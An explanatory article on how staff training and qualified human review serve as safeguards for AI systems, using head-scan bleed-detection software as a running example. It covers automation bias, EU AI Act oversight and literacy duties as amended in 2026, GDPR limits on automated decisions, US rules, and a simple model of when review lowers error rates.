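# Staff Training and Qualified Human Review as Safeguards for AI Systems

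## Who operates, maintains and reviews an AI system

Organisations use staff training and qualified human review to limit the harm an AI system does when it goes wrong. Training teaches the people who work with the system to use it properly and notice its faults. In human review, a person with relevant expertise checks the system's output before it takes effect, or can stop the system while it runs. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies rely on both, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. However, people in several different jobs work with an AI system in daily use, and "human oversight" can refer to the work of any of them.

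### The people around one tool

One example is software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans, which are series of X-ray slices through the patient's head. The software highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. It may also move suspicious scans up the queue. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

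In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull, cleared by the US regulator, on 2,919 head scans. It gave the wrong answer on 592 of them, about one in five. The tool had trouble with very small bleeds, and with calcium deposits and tumours that look like blood on a scan.

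Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this kind of software to show who does what in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at the scan and the software's output and writes the report. The radiologist is an operator, a member of staff who uses an AI system to do a task. The radiologist is also a reviewer, a person who checks AI outputs or actions and may accept, change or reject them. Changing or rejecting what the system proposed is called an override.

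A senior radiologist audits past decisions for problems that a busy colleague missed. This is also review, though it often comes too late to help the patient concerned. A clinical safety officer monitors the software's results over weeks and months for drift, a fall in a model's performance that happens when its input data or operating conditions change. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can cause drift. If the results look bad, the clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected kind of case and report the fault to the company that supplied it. The safety officer and the clinical lead are maintainers, members of staff who monitor, update, repair or withdraw an AI system once it is in use. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the company that built the software is the provider. One person can hold several of these roles.

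Hospitals often do little of the maintainer's work. Fang and colleagues report that radiology AI commonly runs unmonitored after deployment. Where monitoring exists, it frequently consists of informal user complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Even at the Mayo Clinic, a large, well-equipped centre in the United States, a team that has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 has only recently put more effort into monitoring them (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026). Professional bodies have begun to respond. In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first formal guidance on imaging AI, addressed to technologists, physicists, data scientists and administrators as well as doctors (ACR, *First practice parameter for imaging AI*, 2026).

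### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must make a decision before an AI system's output can take effect. A human on the loop is a person who watches a system that acts by itself and can stop or correct it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In practice, the two roles can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the output does not take effect, whereas with a human on the loop, the system keeps running.

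A human is in the loop when software acts on its suggestion only after a person approves it, and on the loop when the software acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within, say, a minute. Changing a single setting can switch a system from the first arrangement to the second, and a distracted reviewer then lets errors through instead of holding up the work.

The radiologist in the example can be in the loop and on the loop at the same time. The radiologist is in the loop for reports because none goes out without the radiologist's signature. If the software reorders the queue by itself, the radiologist is on the loop for the queue because they can only correct an order already in force. Some actions are too fast for either arrangement. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Nobody can step in during the event, although people can adjust beforehand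 how readily the car brakes.

Oversight also varies in how many outputs are reviewed at once. Reviewers can check each output in real time, before it does harm, or assess aggregate performance through weekly logs or monthly audits and change how the system behaves from then on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls people who review aggregate performance "over the loop" and describes the trade-offs of each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring for exceptions takes less effort but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Aggregate review can handle any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. It can also reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a higher rate of missed bleeds in one group of patients.

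The aggregate check often relies on results from the real-time one. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays in the United Kingdom with no radiologist involved. Once radiologists stop reading those images, the hospital can no longer compare their reports with the software's. The paper proposes that radiologists instead report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. A hospital that removes radiologists from routine reporting of these X-rays therefore still has to set aside some of their time for checking.

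These terms are used loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which draws on EU terms from 2019, associates the on-the-loop arrangement with low-risk systems and adds "human-in-command" for a person with ultimate authority over the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the model. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these, and the machine-learning sense offers no protection to the customer whose case the system is handling.

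Almost all practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to on-the-loop supervision. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, add to the pressure for this shift. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to be both operator and reviewer, and must judge actions that arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. If the agent asks for permission at each step, the user stays formally in the loop but becomes prone to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row.

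### What oversight is supposed to achieve

Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, define human oversight by its purpose and result. They do so because a person can be in the loop without protecting anyone, as when a radiologist signs every report without looking at it. Their working definition describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when they should according to professional judgement, established criteria or the law. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

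The word "deliberate" is important here. Somebody has to assign the role, train the person for it and fit it into the organisation, so a doctor who happens to be in the room does not count. The work is usually spread over several layers. The group distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance across many cases, and compliance oversight by officers or regulators who can order a correction or withdraw approval. People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

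Effective oversight can mean handover, error detection or synergy, in increasing order of difficulty. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if a scan never reaches the software's server, the radiologist must notice and read it unaided. Error detection is harder because the software appears to be working. The radiologist has to recognise that the bright patch it marked is calcium, and then decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone. Overriding a correct answer therefore also counts as a failure. A radiologist may be good at one of these and poor at another, for example by reading scans very well unaided but accepting plausible wrong answers from the software.

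The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, and the group tried it on paper in four settings: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. This suggests that the framework helps organisations find gaps, but the group did not measure whether it reduces harm to patients or job applicants. The framework also sets no number for "sufficient". Baum and Laux, both members of the group, use a similar definition in their own paper and concede that how much risk reduction is enough remains a difficult problem.

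They also take a stricter view of who can be an overseer. They define oversight as an on-the-loop role, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of it and may lack critical distance. They accept that a frontline radiologist may have to both take part in the process and oversee it. Their remedy is to put an independent person in another layer, so the senior radiologist's audit checks the reviewer as well as the software.

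### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing evidence against it. It causes errors of commission, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software wrongly flagged one, and errors of omission, as when a radiologist misses a bleed because the software did not flag it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting available contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist skims a scan because the software raised no flag, and so never sees a thin line of blood. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the radiologist sees the line, thinks it is blood, and still signs a normal report because the software found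 nothing.

They illustrate the weak form with a study by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. For the strong form, they cite Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times, or in about 7% of all assisted estimates.

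One objection to treating those figures as evidence of bias is that an expert who is unsure, and who knows the system is usually right, may be sensible to defer to it, and a bad result would then be bad luck. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its assessment of an applicant with an irregular income. The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt that output, but weaker for the pathologists, because the experiment did not control for their confidence and 29 of their 67 changes of mind were improvements.

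Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right, and it overlaps heavily with the weak form of automation bias. It can easily arise with the head-scan software. Fang and colleagues calculated that the tool's "no bleed" answers are right 98% of the time when 5% of scans contain a bleed, which is roughly the rate among their hospital's outpatients. A radiologist who double-checks fifty of those answers will find one mistake on average.

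Weak and strong bias call for different remedies. A reviewer who does not look may benefit from cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The pathologists had already formed their own judgments and then dropped them, so that step alone would not have prevented their errors. Overwork is a separate problem. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. An employer who blames such errors on the reviewer's thinking will pay for training when the department needs more staff.

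Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review by Barot (2024) for the French data protection authority, describes experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes rejected its forecasts in favour of human forecasts that were wrong more often. Reviewers therefore need to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones, because distrusting all of them also leads to errors.

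### What makes a reviewer qualified

"Qualified" can mean having knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the tool, authority to override it, or time to do so. Job titles and certificates mostly indicate knowledge of the subject. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, treats all four as conditions the employer must supply.

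Subject knowledge matters most where a layperson could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with medical images or credit scores. Barot finds that experts tend to rely on algorithms less than novices do. That makes it easier for them to disagree with a wrong output, but also to dismiss a right one out of overconfidence.

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system with an understanding of its limits and risks, and it includes knowledge of the tool itself. The EDPS wants training to cover how the system works, examples of its failures and how to respond to them, the procedure for rejecting an output, and which kind of error does more damage. Familiarity alone is a poor substitute for this training. In a study of psychiatric prescribing that Barot reviews, clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed the recommendations less often, whether the recommendations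 were right or wrong, so their trust was lower but no better matched to the accuracy of the recommendations.

The radiologist may override a single output, but only more senior staff may suspend the software, so a reviewer who sees the same fault every day needs a way to reach them. Reviewers who have formal permission to override a system may still not do so. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

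Very short deliberation pushes people towards the system's suggestion, according to Barot, and Gaube and colleagues list high caseloads and interruptions among the ordinary conditions of head-scan reading. Employers can add a second reviewer, an arrangement known as the four-eyes principle. The second person may check the first one's decision, or the two may judge the case without knowing each other's answer, which keeps one person's mistake from influencing the other. Both methods take up two people's time, so employers tend to reserve them for decisions where a missed mistake would have serious consequences.

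A reviewer's qualifications can also lapse. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation, and it weakens the subject knowledge that the other three conditions depend on. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with an AI agent available may never acquire the underlying skill. A hospital that hires new radiologists after adopting the software will have to decide where they will practice reading scans without it.

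## What laws and standards require of staff and reviewers

The European Union's AI Act treats training and human review as separate duties. Article 4 covers the training of everyone who works with an AI system for a provider or deployer, whatever the system's level of risk. Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight and apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, education or asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

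### Training under Article 4

Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among employees and others acting for them, such as contractors, as the law firm CMS explains in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. They had to do so only "to their best extent", but the intended result was still staff who knew enough about AI.

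The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025), part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have removed this duty from companies. The Commission and the member states would only have encouraged companies to train their staff. The Commission argued that a single duty did not suit every kind of company, was "ineffective in achieving the objective", and weighed most on small firms.

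The EU's two legislative bodies responded differently. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament followed on 26 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *European Parliament Adopts Position on Digital Omnibus AI Act Amendments* (2026). A negotiating table from May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets out their versions of the recital, the passage that explains the article. The Council accepted the move to encouragement but added that companies would still have to train people under other provisions, including Article 26(2). The Parliament wanted to keep an obligation on companies and have the Commission issue guidance on meeting it. It adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's summary of that vote, *Simplification of the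 implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, mentions a duty on providers only, but the Parliament's recital also refers to deployers.

The final text is a compromise in which the Parliament kept the duty on companies, but in a weaker form than the original. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of ...", taking account of what those people already know, where they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. Under a new sentence, companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

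Under the old wording, an inspector at the hospital with the head-scan software could have asked whether the radiologists knew enough about the tool, for example that calcium deposits can cause errors in its results. Under the new wording, the inspector would mainly ask what the hospital did to teach them. A course that every radiologist attended might well be enough, even if none of them remembered it.

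The legislators justified the change by pointing to the burden on smaller companies and saying that a strict duty would not suit every company. They cited no evidence on whether literacy training had reduced errors, and they dropped the Commission's statement that the duty was ineffective.

The European Commission keeps a public collection of AI literacy practices but warns that replicating them does not automatically create a presumption of compliance. National authorities supervise and enforce Article 4 from 2 August 2026, according to a Commission statement that the German company Provimedia quotes in *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026).

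### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design, and it binds the provider. High-risk systems must be built so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

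- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the head-scan software, the provider might warn the hospital about very small bleeds and calcium deposits, give the radiologist a simple way to dismiss a flag, and make sure scans still reach the radiologist when someone switches the software off.

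The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give the oversight role to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define "necessary" or set any qualification, hours of training or test, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. A hospital could therefore meet the training requirement with a morning's instruction or a month's, and would have to defend its choice only if somebody challenged it. The July 2026 amendment did not change this paragraph, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

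Article 26 also makes some of the maintainer's work compulsory, and many hospitals now do less than it requires. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

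The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a street camera against a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer before giving their own. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check would often matter most, it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

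None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law. The 2028 date probably applies to the head-scan software. The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

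Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy head-scan software in 2029 that its maker never had to design for oversight under Article 14.

Providers can also avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) by deciding that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk. A system may qualify, for instance, if it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and does not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias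 can lead people to defer to a system even when its maker intended it only as support. They would also have the provider check its safeguards against this bias before claiming the exemption.

### Can a regulator enforce awareness of automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why the legislators chose this bias and left out others, such as undue distrust of algorithms. An opinion from the Parliament referred to experiments on over-reliance and called for "appropriate training", but the final recitals omit that explanation.

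Laux and Ruschemeier first criticize Article 14 for making the provider, rather than the deployer or both, responsible for awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training, and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, most of which the deployer controls. A provider might add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and consider the duty met, while a hospital using the system gives each radiologist more scans than anyone can read carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "necessary" training and support under Article 26 include measures against the bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and a deployer could contest it.

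Awareness of automation bias is harder to prove, because a warning in a manual does not show that anyone took it in. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose judging the duty by its effect. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, evidence that reviewers were biased would suggest that the provider or deployer had failed. However, a single wrong decision rarely reveals bias. A radiologist who signs off on a scan after the software missed a bleed may have trusted the software too much, or may have looked carefully and made an honest mistake. Researchers usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating such an experiment for a court case would be slow and expensive. There is no standard test for automation bias that a court could use instead.

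People also often disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider states that its software selects people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold, though with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have met it. The human overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed percentages. If the overseer approves the list, an investigator cannot easily tell whether this was bias or a reasonable judgment.

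For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert testimony about working conditions. A psychologist could examine what the company told its reviewers about over-reliance, or use time stamps to see whether they approved decisions faster than they could have read them. Such testimony requires good records, but deployers have to keep the system's logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. Those logs also may not show how long a reviewer spent on each case.

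A duty that covers only over-reliance could also lead a provider to protect itself by designing its system to make reviewers doubt its output and reject more of it. Rejecting correct outputs would then harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this harm because, even when the reviewer is wrong, a human has still made the decision.

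Laux and Ruschemeier propose adding a "state-of-research clause" to the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies are writing to help companies comply with the Act. The clause would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with current findings on how people work with AI, and would cover other biases besides automation bias. At its most demanding, it could mean testing each oversight arrangement to find out how often its reviewers follow wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards bodies would impose such an expensive step everywhere, so they offer a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

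A checklist would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a company limits caseloads or records reviewers' own judgments first. It would also be weaker evidence, since a company could meet every item and still have reviewers who miss errors. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may capture the writing of standards, and that researchers still disagree about causes and remedies. They chose standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. Legislators amended it a year later but left the wording on automation bias unchanged. The delay to the standards leaves more time to add such a clause before the oversight duties apply.

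### When a human signature is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits how far an organisation can avoid its rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has consented.

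The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. If the score in practice determined the outcome, the automated step itself counted as the decision, even if a lender's employee had real power to decide otherwise.

A company can therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. It may have trained its loan officers, warned them about automation bias and authorised them to override the score, but Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply if they nearly always defer to it. An applicant will find this difficult to prove because outsiders can rarely see how an employee reached a decision.

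The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives similar advice in its 2025 paper on human oversight, which it offers as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it recommends that the organisation treat the system as if it were operating by itself and design the human check accordingly.

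It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. They overlap with the requirements in Article 26 but are more specific about what can go wrong:

| Condition | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A working way to stop the system or override its decision |
| Access to information | Enough relevant information to understand and evaluate the decision |
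| Agency | Real freedom to override when appropriate |
| Fitting intentions | A commitment to fair decisions and to the rights of the people affected |

The EDPS takes the condition of agency partly from Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight. Poland's public employment service shows how this condition can go unmet. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

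A reviewer's intentions depend partly on the employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. More training would not have removed those targets. In a Commission experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending, professionals also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

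The EDPS goes further than the AI Act by asking organisations to check whether oversight works. It recommends regular external audits of how often reviewers accept outputs uncritically, whether they have enough time, and whether their training teaches them to question the system. It also suggests testing reviewers during ordinary work. Airport security software does this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. Because the employer knows which threats are fictional, it can measure how many its reviewers notice. None of these recommendations is binding. Articles 14 and 26 of the Act require competent people and effective oversight, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or prescribes a test to measure it.

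### American rules and international standards

Four texts from outside EU law address the same problem but differ in legal force. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons and binds the department.

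The two binding texts are the most specific about training. Under the memorandum, the people who operate a high-impact system need enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. This training should be repeated and specific to the system. Under the directive, operators and commanders must learn how a weapon's autonomous functions work and what their limits are in realistic conditions. NIST recommends that organisations train staff and partners in risk management, and that they define, assess and document operators' proficiency. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to decide for itself what competence people need if their work affects the performance of its AI, and to make sure they have it.

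None of the four documents requires a person to approve every output. Agencies must provide human oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable, and people harmed by a decision should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. NIST asks organisations to define the roles of people and AI when they work together, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose its controls after assessing its own risks. The weapons directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, so the phrase does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The directive also recognises weapons that select and engage targets by themselves while an operator supervises and can intervene.

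The laws and standards differ most in what an organisation has to prove. Nobody checks whether a company follows the NIST framework unless a customer or another rule requires a check. Federal agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them afterwards and document their compliance. They must stop using a system that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The required tests concern the system's performance, so an agency could pass them without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

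ISO/IEC 42001 is the most explicit about training. An organisation that trains people to fill a gap in competence must evaluate whether the training was effective and keep evidence that they are competent. The amended Article 4 does not require this. However, under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation chooses how to measure effectiveness, so an auditor might accept a quiz at the end of a course, which would not show whether the staff later caught more errors.

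Of these rules, the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires the most realistic testing. The department must verify and test weapons under realistic operating conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

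## Why a trained reviewer should reduce errors, and when one adds them

People who write rules requiring human review usually assume that having a competent person check an AI system's output will make the result safer. Whether it does depends partly on the purpose of the review. Some reasons for human review concern accuracy and become weaker as AI systems improve. Others concern how an organisation treats the people it makes decisions about, and would apply even to a very accurate system.

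### Five reasons for human review

The most familiar reason for having a trained person review an AI's output is to catch errors. A reviewer can do this even if the AI is more accurate overall, because the two may make different mistakes. A radiologist who misses more bleeds than the software may still recognise a calcium deposit that the software has marked as blood. However, the radiologist has to know when to override the software.

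A reviewer can also supply context that the system lacks. For example, software that processes only a head scan has no information about the brain surgery the patient had the day before. This reason for human review weakens if the developer gives the system the patient's records.

A third purpose is to have someone who can take over when the system fails, since even a very accurate system is no use while its server is down. Staff can take over only if they can still do the work unaided.

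The person affected may also want someone to be accountable to them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the expectation that judges, social workers and other officials will respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules cannot fully anticipate. Even if the algorithm is rarely wrong, a benefit claimant may want an official to listen to an objection and explain the decision, but that official must have the power to change the outcome.

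Finally, organisations use human review to assign responsibility. Courts and employers cannot punish software, so they look for a person who approved its output. This reason also still applies when the software becomes more accurate, but holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if the reviewer had real control.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, treat error correction, resilience, dignity and accountability as separate roles for the person in the loop. They warn that carelessly combining a person with an algorithm can produce the weaknesses of both. The person can slow the algorithm down and make it less consistent, while the algorithm's speed can leave the person too little time to make an informed decision.

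### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs by changing them to wrong ones. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if the errors it removes, *ed*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging this gives the condition:

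*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

For example, a reviewer might correct 50% of the wrong outputs (*d*) and spoil 5% of the correct ones (*f*), so *d*/*f* is 10. The table gives the results for 1,000 outputs.

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review | *d*/*f* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 4 |
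| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 9 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 | 49 |

The reviewer cuts the error rate from 20% to 14% and from 10% to 9.5%, but raises it from 2% to 5.9%. Although the reviewer is equally skilled in each case, a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change by mistake. With this reviewer, the error rate stays the same when the AI is wrong about 9% of the time.

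An employer who later learns the right answers can apply the same test from the override records, without estimating *d* or *f*. Review lowers the error rate only if overrides correct more errors than they introduce. The reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces 45 with the 10% system, but corrects 10 and introduces 49 with the 2% system.

A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. A reviewer who always substitutes their own answer replaces the AI's error rate with their own, so they help only if theirs is lower. A less accurate reviewer must therefore be selective about which answers they change, and more so as the AI improves.

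The example keeps *d* and *f* fixed to isolate the effect of *e*. In practice, a reviewer who rarely sees an error may check less carefully, which lowers *d*, and override less often, which lowers *f*. The formula can therefore show what a reviewer has to achieve, but their actual performance has to be measured.

### When one mistake does more harm than the other

So far every error has counted equally, but a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm. To allow for this, the right-hand side of the condition can be multiplied by the harm of spoiling a correct output, divided by the harm of leaving an error in place:

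*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × (harm from a spoiled output ÷ harm from an uncorrected error)

Fang and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the head-scan software's "no bleed" answers are wrong, which matches the last row of the table. In 1,000 of these answers, the example reviewer would find 10 of the 20 missed bleeds and raise 49 false alarms. Review would increase the number of errors from 20 to 59, but it would still reduce total harm if a missed bleed did more than 4.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is plausible if the missed bleed delays surgery and the false alarm leads only to another scan.

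When the software reports a bleed, wrongly overruling it does more harm than wrongly accepting it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 such flags are false. The same reviewer would dismiss 200 of the false flags, but also 30 of the 600 real ones, so errors would fall from 400 to 230. However, if a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the 30 missed bleeds do as much harm as 300 false alarms. That outweighs the 200 false alarms the reviewer removed, so patients are worse off. A hospital might therefore let a radiologist add a finding freely but ask for a second opinion before anyone dismisses a flag.

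The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. A radiologist who spends the morning rechecking "no bleed" answers has less time for other patients, so review may not be worth doing if its calculated gain is small.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each catch half of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss a quarter. Out of 100 wrong outputs, the first reviewer misses 50, and the second misses 25 of those.

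The benefit is smaller if the same outputs mislead both people. Suppose that 50 of the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 80% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and each reviewer catches only 20%. Each person still catches half of all errors. But 40 of the 50 errors that get past the first reviewer are subtle, so the second reviewer catches only 16 of the 50, and the pair miss 34 errors instead of 25. If both people always catch the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new.

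*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. The plant had at least two of every safety system, yet several failed together. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they judged its level from a different tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Another operator reading the same gauges would probably have agreed with them. Similarly, a second radiologist who does not see the software's answer is not influenced by it, but may still mistake a calcium deposit for blood.

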